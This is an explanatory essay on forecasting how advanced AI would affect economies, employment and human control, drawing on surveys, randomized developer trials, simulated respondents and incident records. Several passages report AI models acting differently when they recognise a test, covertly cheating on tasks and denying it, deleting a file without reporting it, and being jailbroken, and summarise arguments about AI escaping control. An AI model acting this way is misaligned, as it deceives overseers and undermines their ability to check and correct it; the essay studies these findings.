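# Forecasting a future with advanced AI when no controlled experiment is possible

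## What is being forecast, and what would count as evidence?

"Advanced AI" means AI systems that outperform people at most cognitive work, whether or not such systems exist yet. Forecasting its effects means predicting how it would change economies, jobs and political power. Economists, AI researchers, policy analysts and professional forecasters study the subject. They cannot run a controlled experiment on the future, so they rely on trend lines, economic and social theory, historical comparison, scenarios and expert judgment.

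All of these methods can be applied to the question of what would happen to output, employment and human control if AI systems outperformed people at most work. Published estimates of AI's effect on output alone differ widely. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares two. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add roughly 0.9 to 1.6% to gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a year) over a decade. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could enable growth of 10 to 20% every year. After ten years at those rates, an economy would be about two and a half to six times its starting size.

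The two men may disagree about how economies work or about what AI will be able to do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that growth estimates differ largely because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loose label for AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board) and most economists do not. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by asking economists, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) to predict US growth and employment under the same descriptions of AI progress. If they disagreed only about capabilities, their forecasts should have converged once everyone assumed the same capabilities. The forecasts did not converge, and most of the experts' disagreement about the long run was about what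 highly capable AI would do to the economy. I would trust this measurement over the first paper's impression, but the descriptions covered AI in 2030 and the long-run forecasts were for 2050, so some of the disagreement attributed to economics may be about AI progress after 2030.

### Shown, used, felt

A date for "when AI arrives" can refer to at least three events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it) from when ordinary products and workplaces depend on it, and from when productivity, employment or the balance of power measurably shifts. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may therefore both be right. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains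 came two to four decades after adoption. That delay is a poor guide to how long AI's effects will take, though, because software spreads over existing networks (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough AI could help install itself.

One person can forecast a different date for each event. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He also gives even odds that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after gaining that ability. In the scenario he considers most likely, AI gains the ability in 2031, more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s, and output surges from then into the early 2040s. (The most likely year is earlier than the even-odds year because he gives a 25% chance to dates after 2045, which pushes the median later.)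 He expects AI that outclasses the top human geniuses to appear before human-level AI has finished spreading, so the events may overlap.

Smaller forecasts are easier to check. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff writer at the research group Epoch AI tried to hand three pieces of their own work to AI agents, then estimated when AI would succeed. The writer gave even odds that AI could rebuild an interactive economic model by about the end of 2027, and that it could write a publishable article by around the start of 2029. The writer did not expect to be out of work by then. As AI takes over some tasks, the job shifts toward whatever AI still does badly, and that can go on for years.

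A gap between two forecast dates does not always reflect slow adoption. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that AI researchers gave even odds of machines beating people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116. Both survey questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so the later date was not meant to include time for deployment, though the summary by Sarma and colleagues assumes it does. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction. If they didn't, two descriptions of nearly the same capability produced answers 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues do not know why.

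Human control is the hardest part of the running question to measure. Governments publish regular statistics on output and jobs, but not on control. Alexander speaks of a "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, and he gives even odds that it comes within ten years of AGI. The claim is meaningful, but that point could pass without anyone noticing, and no data series would show when it had. A forecaster who wants a checkable answer has to choose a proxy, such as whether operators can still shut down the AI systems that run a country's power grid, and then argue that it tracks human control.

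### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A *forecast* states how likely an outcome is, precisely enough that someone can check it later. An example is "There is a 20% chance that fewer than 58% of American adults will be in the labor force in 2035."

A *projection* is a calculation of what would follow if stated assumptions held, with no claim that they will. For example, the Congressional Budget Office's model, run on its own assumptions, yields a participation rate of about 62.2% in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares this figure with the economists' answers.

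A *scenario* is a coherent account of one possible future, with or without a probability. One example is "By 2030 AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can assist in any home or factory."

Climate science makes much the same distinctions. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* says a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". The UK Office for Statistics Regulation's *Forecasts and projections*, however, reserves "projection" for extensions of past trends that leave out planned policy changes. Readers tend to overlook these distinctions. The National Academies observe that the US Census Bureau's population projections are not unconditional forecasts, "although many users may want to interpret them that way."

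The *conditional forecast* lies between these. It is a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another happens. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected participation to fall to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. This does not contradict the budget office's 62.2%, because the two figures rest on different assumptions. Conditional forecasts are a good way to find out what people think advanced AI would do, but they can be scored only if the condition comes true. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, so by their own estimate the forecasts that bear most directly on the running question will probably never be tested.

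### Base rates, and when they run out

A couple planning a new kitchen wants to know whether the work will run late. They ask ten neighbors who have had kitchens done, and seven had delays. The ten neighbors are the *reference class*, the past cases the couple treats as comparable, and 70% is the *base rate*, how often the outcome occurred among them. If they had asked only the three neighbors who used the same builder, they might have got a different number, and they couldn't use arithmetic to decide which group was the better comparison. Economists in the survey who expected slow effects pointed to electrification, automobiles and personal computers. A critic can reply that advanced AI might be able to do its own installation, which none of those technologies could.

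A case is *out of distribution* when it differs from the cases in the data in ways the data do not cover. A driver who has made ten thousand trips around Phoenix has excellent evidence about the next one but almost none about driving on black ice, and another ten thousand trips in the desert would not help. Similarly, all existing employment statistics come from economies in which people were better than machines at most cognitive work, while the running question is about an economy in which they are not.

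*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which a forecaster announced a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at 70%. One day's weather can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Calibration alone also doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who announces 30% every morning will be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

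### Keeping score

How, then, should one grade a probability? Meteorologists had been arguing over the verification of forecasts for more than half a century when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up the problem at the US Weather Bureau. The score that bears his name, in the form now common for yes-or-no questions, is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gave 20% to an event that then happens scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Someone who gave it 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Saying 50% always earns 0.25.

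Because the errors are squared, forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks each of ten events is 20% likely, and two of them happen. Answering 20% throughout gives two scores of 0.64 and eight of 0.04, an average of 0.16. Rounding down to 0% gives an average of 0.20, and hedging at 50% gives 0.25. In general, if the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest exactly when p = q.

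A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The person who scored 0.64 may have been right to say 20%, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Telling skill from luck takes many *resolved questions*, meaning questions whose outcomes are known. A question about 2050 will not resolve until then, so the track record for AI forecasts comes mostly from short-range questions.

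### The usual order of evidence

Researchers who study cause and effect usually rank the controlled experiment as the strongest kind of evidence. In a controlled experiment, the researcher decides at random who gets the treatment and compares them with those who do not. For the running question, that would require two groups of similar economies, one with advanced AI and one without, which is not possible.

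The next kind of evidence is a natural experiment, in which a rule or an accident determines who receives a treatment. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive of a US program for workers displaced by foreign trade. It used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff, who should differ in little except the treatment. The program shortened spells of unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average and raised cumulative earnings by more than $18,000. This is good evidence about helping displaced workers in an economy that still has jobs for them. No such evidence exists for advanced AI either, since no country has had it while a similar neighbor went without. Even the effects of existing AI are hard to isolate. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found early-career employment falling in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found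 similar declines in Denmark, but no strong link to which firms had adopted the technology, so the declines may have another cause.

The next rung down is statistics on similar cases. Whether we have these depends on what one accepts as similar, and I think we partly do. Theory comes next. There is plenty of it, but the standard economic models do not determine how rapid technological change affects employment in the short run. Judgment is at the bottom. Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, notes that forecasters often fall back on judgment when historical data are scarce, uncertainty is large or the system is complex, because statistical methods do poorly there. The running question meets all three conditions.

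The ranking has exceptions. Astronomers predict eclipses from theory and observation, without running controlled experiments on the Moon, and a predicted eclipse date deserves more confidence than the result of a small drug trial. The theory deserves that confidence because a long run of its predictions could have failed and didn't. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) concludes that no existing tool can reliably predict the future of AI, but that the tools are still worth using because they widen the range of futures people consider. That seems right to me for distant and unprecedented developments, but it is too sweeping for a forecast of American growth in 2030, which anyone will be able to check in a few years.

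### Other fields that cannot experiment

Macroeconomists can't raise interest rates in one copy of a country and hold them steady in another, but they have decades of quarterly figures from dozens of countries, recurring recessions, and forecasts that come due every year, so they can at least detect a bad model. Demographers are in an even better position. They know that next year's population is this year's plus births, minus deaths, plus net migration, so they are uncertain only about the inputs. The National Academies describe how official demographers handle this uncertainty by publishing several projections with different assumptions about fertility, mortality and migration.

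The study of war comes closer to the AI case. Historians can list roughly a hundred wars between states since the early nineteenth century, enough for rough base rates. But no two nuclear-armed states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so strategists have had to rely on theories of deterrence, war games and judgment. Gruetzemacher traces modern scenario planning partly to military war games and to work at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Nuclear strategists at least knew the weapon's effects, because engineers had set off bombs and measured the blast, and the open question was what people would do with it. Forecasters of advanced AI also don't know what the technology will be able to do.

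## Why can no controlled experiment settle the question?

Suppose a programmer fixes a bug in 50 minutes with help from an AI tool. To find out whether the tool saved time, one would have to know how long the same programmer would have needed for the same bug, on the same day, without it. Statisticians call these two times the *potential outcomes* of the task. The effect of the tool on task *i* is the difference between them:

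τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

where Yᵢ(1) is the time with the tool and Yᵢ(0) the time without it. If the programmer would have needed 60 minutes alone, the effect is −10 minutes. But nobody will ever observe the 60 minutes, because the programmer has already fixed the bug.

Experimenters can't measure AI's effect on a single task, so they estimate its average effect over many. They flip a coin for each task to decide whether the programmer may use AI, then compare the average times of the two groups. If programmers chose for themselves, they might save AI for their hardest bugs, and AI would look slow even if it sped up every one of them. A coin flip doesn't depend on a task's difficulty, so with enough tasks both groups contain about the same mix of hard and easy ones, and the only systematic difference between them is whether AI was allowed.

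### When the unit is a whole society

In the running question, the unit is a society instead of a bug. Y(1) might be American output, employment and human control in 2040 with advanced AI, and Y(0) the same outcomes that year without it.

Researchers can't run a controlled experiment on advanced AI because it doesn't exist yet. They can give people today's AI systems, but the effects of these weaker systems may not show what more advanced ones would do. For example, a worker may become more valuable when AI does half of their job, but not when AI does all of it, because there is no work left for them to do.

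There is also no control group. A researcher with unlimited power might try to assign advanced AI to countries at random, but there are only about two hundred countries, they differ widely, and they trade with each other. A country without advanced AI would still buy goods from countries that had it and compete with them for customers.

That problem exists inside countries too. A simple comparison of two groups assumes that treating one unit does not affect the others, and in an economy it usually does. Suppose a researcher gives an AI tool to 100 randomly chosen translators in a country with 20,000 of them. The 100 translate twice as much and earn more. If all 20,000 had the tool, the supply of translation would double, prices would fall, and translators might earn less than before, an effect the small trial could not have detected.

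Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) measured an effect of this kind in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* They studied job-search help for young unemployed graduates in France. They randomly set the share of job seekers who would get help in each of 235 local labor markets, then randomly chose the individuals. Eight months later, the graduates who got help were more likely to have a stable job, but partly at the expense of those who didn't. In an ordinary trial, a job that moved from one graduate to another would have looked like a new job. The researchers could tell the difference by comparing labor markets, but advanced AI would reach all of them at once.

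Finally, some outcomes are permanent. Doctors can stop a drug trial early if patients on the drug start dying, and return the survivors to the usual treatment. A government that disliked AI's effect on employment could perhaps tax or restrict AI, but people who had lost control of their AI systems could not end the experiment.

### A real trial, and its sequel

Researchers can run controlled experiments on smaller questions. In the first half of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and help improve) and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on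 their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers completed 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

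Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or numbers of submissions, which AI can inflate without getting any more work done. METR's developers defined each task before the coin flip, so the only thing left to measure was time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (S = +19%), with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but slightly harder tasks had ended up in the AI group by chance. The researchers corrected for this using the developers' own estimates of how long each task would take, collected before the coin flip.

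Almost everyone had expected the opposite. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, economists predicted 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. Even after finishing, the developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%. Their time estimates for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they had a fair sense of which tasks were long, but they got the direction of AI's effect wrong. That mistake is understandable, because a developer who has just finished a task with AI remembers how long it took but has to imagine how long it would have taken without AI.

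Screen recordings suggest that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. There was some evidence that the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, which left them with less need for AI help, contributed to the 19% slowdown. The study used early-2025 tools, and Becker and colleagues warn against assuming the same result for new projects or unfamiliar code.

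METR (2026) then tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, including Claude Code and Codex, which can do longer programming tasks on their own. The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and by more than these estimates, because of which developers and tasks had dropped out of the data.

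More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them twenty. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some developers ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken.

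A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks where it helps. In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the rest, so the total falls from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks where AI helps, the measured total falls from 70 hours to 54, a saving of 23%. If the developer withholds all five, the measured saving is zero.

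METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that developers cannot pick, and randomizing developers instead of tasks. Randomizing developers would stop them from holding back tasks, but it would require half the developers to give up AI entirely, and even fewer might agree to take part. As a technology becomes more useful, volunteers for the control group get harder to find. Even a perfect trial of this kind would leave most of the employment question open, because the number of programming jobs depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper, which cannot be measured by timing tasks.

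### One chance to get it right

The permanence of some outcomes is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. They argue that developers can safely test methods for controlling AI only on systems too weak to overpower people, but will eventually have to rely on those methods with a system strong enough to do so. Because good behavior from a system that could not have escaped is poor evidence about one that can, they argue, the first real test comes with the stronger system, and nobody can repeat it if it fails. They add that engineers rarely get complicated things right the first time, even when they understand them far better than anyone understands AI. Their example is space probes, which engineers have lost after years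 of careful work because nobody could reach them to make repairs.

The usual reply is that there will be many tries before the one that matters. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people may have to get some critical attempt right the first time, but rejects the claim that they can't learn much from experiments and failures before it. Companies release AI systems in steps, each somewhat more capable than the last, so a control method that would fail on a very strong system may well fail first, and less harmfully, on a moderately strong one.

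Aircraft engineers have a comparable problem. Above a certain speed, a wing can start to flutter and tear itself apart, so engineers need to find that speed without exceeding it. Test pilots speed up in small steps, and at each step engineers measure how quickly vibrations in the wing die away. The vibrations usually last longer as the aircraft nears the dangerous speed, which warns the engineers before anything breaks.

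Gradual deployment of AI protects people to the extent that the steps are small and trouble shows up in a mild form before a fatal one. The steps might not be small if AI systems take over AI research and make it much faster. Christiano is right that failures in weaker systems teach developers a lot, and the book's argument is weaker if it needs them to teach nothing. But a long series of successful small steps does not make the last one safe unless the measurements would have revealed a problem.

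That is harder to count on with AI than with wings, because a language model may behave differently when it takes a situation for a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. The ability also seems to grow with capability. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues found that the internal signals separating tests from real use get stronger as models get larger.

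In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that the models they studied acted covertly less often when they took a situation for a test than when they did not. A clean test result could therefore mean only that a model behaves well in tests. Testers can make their tests more realistic and study records of real use, but neither helps much with the rare situations that matter most. For example, there are no records of an AI system with a real opportunity to take over a country's power grid, and it would be hard to stage one convincingly.

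### Simulated people

Researchers might be able to run the experiment on an artificial society instead of a real one. In a method called *silicon sampling*, a researcher describes a person and a situation to a language model, asks how that person would respond, and repeats this for thousands of people. In principle, this avoids every obstacle above, because a researcher could run the same simulated society twice, with and without advanced AI, and delete both copies afterwards. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) surveys such work, including studies that used simulated people to examine macroeconomic activity and to try out a basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents.

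Using language models to predict how people will respond has worked surprisingly well where researchers have been able to check the predictions against real experiments. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used GPT-4 to predict how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and the predictions were at least as good as those of human forecasters. Accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, so memorization alone does not explain the result.

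GPT-4 predicted the sizes of the effects less accurately. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, points out that in the version the team later published in *Nature*, its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Such a model can help a health department choose between two vaccination messages. It is much less help with the running question, because nearly everyone agrees that advanced AI would affect employment but people disagree about how much.

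GPT-4 also had trouble with interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. *The AI interviewer* describes an attempt by Cui and colleagues to use GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. The model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An economy is full of interactions. For example, whether a laid-off accountant retrains may depend on whether other accountants have been laid off too.

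Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated particular individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the paper's current version) then predicted their answers to questions whose answers it had not seen. It was right 72.8% of the time. When the participants were asked again two weeks later, they repeated their answers only 79.5% of the time, so the model seems to have come close to the highest accuracy that could be expected. But even always guessing the most common answer would have scored 59.3%, and a model given only each person's demographics did barely better, at 60.4%.

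The participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with another player. The model predicted their choices no better than guessing the average choice for everybody, and the long interviews did not help. The simulated players favored the most profitable choices too strongly. Their survey answers were also too closely related, with an average correlation between pairs of answers of 0.21, against 0.12 among the real participants. These flaws are serious for a simulated economy, which consists of people making decisions about money. Agents who think too much alike might all panic or all spend at once when real people would not.

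Simulated surveys tend to be less accurate on new questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that one simulation came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The study was published by Verasight, a polling firm with an interest in the answer. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, which also surveys real people, report in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that simulated surveys estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Their companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), adds that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

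Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, looked for the cause by rewording 30 moral scenarios so that the text hardly changed but the meaning did. In one scenario, they changed the reason a person cuts off an elder's beard from "to shame him" to "to shave him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4, the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, went from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all the scenarios, human ratings moved by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Centaur, a model trained on about ten million responses from psychology experiments, did better, but its ratings still moved by only 1.25.

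These models are old, and newer ones may well detect what happened to the beard. But the wider argument by Schröder and colleagues doesn't depend on the older models. Researchers run experiments to learn about situations that existing data do not cover ("otherwise, why run the study?"), and a model trained on existing data has the least relevant information about those situations.

A simulation can also give the right answers for the wrong reasons. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked five models and two groups of people to judge a physician who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet. The models ranked the physician's character as people did, but they portrayed whistleblowers as more helpful and less self-interested than people did. A simulation that gets people's motives wrong may stop giving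 the right answers when circumstances change what those motives lead people to do.

Advanced AI would change circumstances a great deal. Everything that language models have learned about work comes from people in economies that needed human labor. A model asked how a town would respond if no employer ever needed its residents again would have to extrapolate from accounts of factory closures, retirement, lottery winners and science fiction. Its answer might be good, but no such town exists to check it against. The simulation would also need someone to play the advanced AI, and neither existing models nor the human players in role-played games can reliably come up with strategies that are beyond them.

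The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes measuring something, which requires that it exist, from forecasting something that hasn't happened yet. Recht is baffled by the enthusiasm for silicon sampling, but he sees nothing wrong with using models to forecast. Forecasters can predict an election without talking to voters. By that standard, a simulated society with advanced AI is a forecasting model, and people have to establish whether to trust it as they do with other forecasting models, by checking its predictions. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters of general AI have no stock of resolved forecasts to calibrate against, and that the field's influential models lack independent validation. Simulating ten thousand agents instead of a hundred doesn't help, because all of them run on the same unchecked assumptions about how people would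 behave.

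## Why do records of existing AI systems not carry over?

Forecasters can study what real AI systems have already done instead of simulating a society. AI companies have logged billions of interactions, far more data than insurers use to set premiums, and real users try things that no tester would think of. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes contests in which people try to get AI models to break their rules. In one count, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would move that figure by little more than a hundredth of a percentage point.

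Records on this scale are excellent evidence about the systems and uses they come from, but the forecast is about more capable systems with more freedom to act, in an economy that has reorganized around them.

### What a clean record can establish

Suppose an AI system has handled a million requests without a serious failure. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If each request has a chance r of failing, independently of the others, the chance of n clean requests in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians look for the r that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

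(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A million requests without a failure give an upper bound of about 3 failures per million, with 95% confidence.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no serious complications from keyhole operations. None of the published series he examined included an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or loss of a limb. But some series were so small that the true risk could have been as high as 12 in 100, and even in the most reassuring one it could have been 4 in 1,000.

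Even with a bound of 3 per million, a system that handled a billion requests a day could fail 3,000 times a day. The bound also holds only for the same system, with the same kinds of users and the same opportunities to fail. If the system could have moved money without anyone's approval in only 200 of the million requests, then n for unauthorized payments is 200 and the bound is 1.5%. If an AI system has never had access to a power grid, n for sabotaging one is zero, and its record gives no bound. The opportunities also have to look real, since some models behave differently when they recognize a test.

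When n is small or zero, the estimate has to come from something other than the trials. Bayesian statisticians start from a *prior*, a probability distribution for what they believed before seeing the data. One common "neutral" prior gives an expected failure rate of 1/(n + 2) after n clean trials, and another gives half of 1/(n + 1). After a million clean trials, the estimates are about 1 in a million and 1 in two million. With no trials, both are 50%, a number that comes entirely from the choice of prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends putting outside knowledge into the prior, and warns that bounds chosen for caution can backfire in later calculations. For instance, a hospital that treated 3/n as the actual risk would reject almost every new operation because few patients had undergone it.

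### Counting failures

Most collections of AI incidents, by contrast, contain plenty of failures but no count of the occasions on which nothing went wrong. In *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the website Reward Hacking in the Wild lists 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, of which an AI classifier rated 121 severe. According to the site, nobody has verified the reports. Even if they are all accurate, they do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed over the same period. If reports double, agents may be failing twice as often, people may be using them twice as much, or more people may be posting about failures.

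METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more careful but also has gaps. Eighteen of its incidents come from METR's own capability tests, and METR left out some of the cheating it found there. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. This is only somewhat reassuring, because an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear in the collection.

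Failure counts also depend on how hard people look. Cybench is a set of hacking exercises for testing AI systems. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs, and that another audit found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Its own study of 22 models found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. These studies used different models and denominators, so the differences between their figures don't show that cheating became more common. NIST also warns that its current detection tool may have missed cases.

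Cheating rates can change even when the models and tasks stay the same. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat, with increasingly strict warnings, the overall rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. A cheating rate therefore depends on the model, its instructions and its tasks, and a forecaster has to guess all three for a system that does not exist.

### How much models differ

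Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by running each of 25 scenarios repeatedly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one failure in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Studying Gemini 3.8 Flash over millions of runs would have given a very precise estimate of its cheating rate, but that estimate would have been about eight times too high for Gemini 4 Neon. Rates differed even between two versions of Gemini 4 that the tracker lists six days apart, with Neon at 8.0% and Hydrogen at 18.6%.

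The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so knowing who built a model helps predict how often it will cheat. But developers change their training methods, and a low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on others. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

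A forecaster who wants a base rate for advanced AI has to choose among these numbers. The rate could be under 1% or over 60%, depending on which existing model advanced AI most resembles, and advanced AI may not closely resemble any of them.

### How far is too far?

Political scientists have a test for whether a question goes beyond the data. King and Zeng (2006) illustrate the problem in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*. With ordinary American data, a researcher can estimate how much a president's approval rating would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same equation also gives a number for a rise of 200 points, but nobody should believe it. King and Zeng wanted a test that would work in less obvious cases.

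Each observed case can be treated as a point, with one coordinate for each variable. With two variables, a rubber band stretched around all the points would enclose their *convex hull*, which contains every weighted average of the observed cases. Questions about points inside the hull require interpolation, while those about points outside it require extrapolation.

Suppose researchers score AI systems for capability and autonomy (how much they do without a person checking), and the four systems they have observed score (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 2). A new system at (2, 2) is inside the hull of these scores because it is halfway between (2, 1) and (2, 3). A system at (8, 6) is far outside, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, and the highest observed scores are 4 for capability and 3 for autonomy.

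A system at (4, 3) is also outside the hull, though less obviously. Researchers have seen a capability of 4 and an autonomy of 3, but never both in one system. A weighted average of the observed systems has a capability of 4 only if all the weight is on the system at (4, 2), which has an autonomy of 2. Developers often build new products by combining familiar parts, such as a stronger model, a longer time limit and access to a company's email. The combination can be outside the hull even when there are good records for every part.

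Outside the hull, the answer depends heavily on which curve the researcher chooses. Say the four systems made 10, 8, 8 and 6 serious errors per thousand tasks, and for simplicity that only capability matters. Three ordinary curves come within half an error of every observation:

| Curve | Capability 1 | Capability 2 | Capability 4 | Capability 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed errors | 10 | 8 and 8 | 6 | none observed |
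| Straight line | 9.6 | 8.3 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| Power law | 10.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Quadratic | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

At capability 8, errors nearly vanish on one curve and return to their starting level on another. Both outcomes are plausible. More capable systems might make fewer mistakes, or people might trust them with harder work until the mistakes come back. A confidence interval around one of the curves can't show which is right, because researchers calculate it by assuming that the curve has the right shape. More observations at capabilities 1 to 4 could show which curve fits best there, but not whether the same shape continues to 8.

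King and Zeng prove a general version of this. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that give about the same answer at the center of the data. At a point x whose distance from the center is d,

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × d, approximately

where L₁ and L₂ limit how steeply each model can rise or fall. The further the point is from the data, the more the two models can disagree. They don't have to disagree, since the formula gives only an upper limit, but nothing in the data prevents it.

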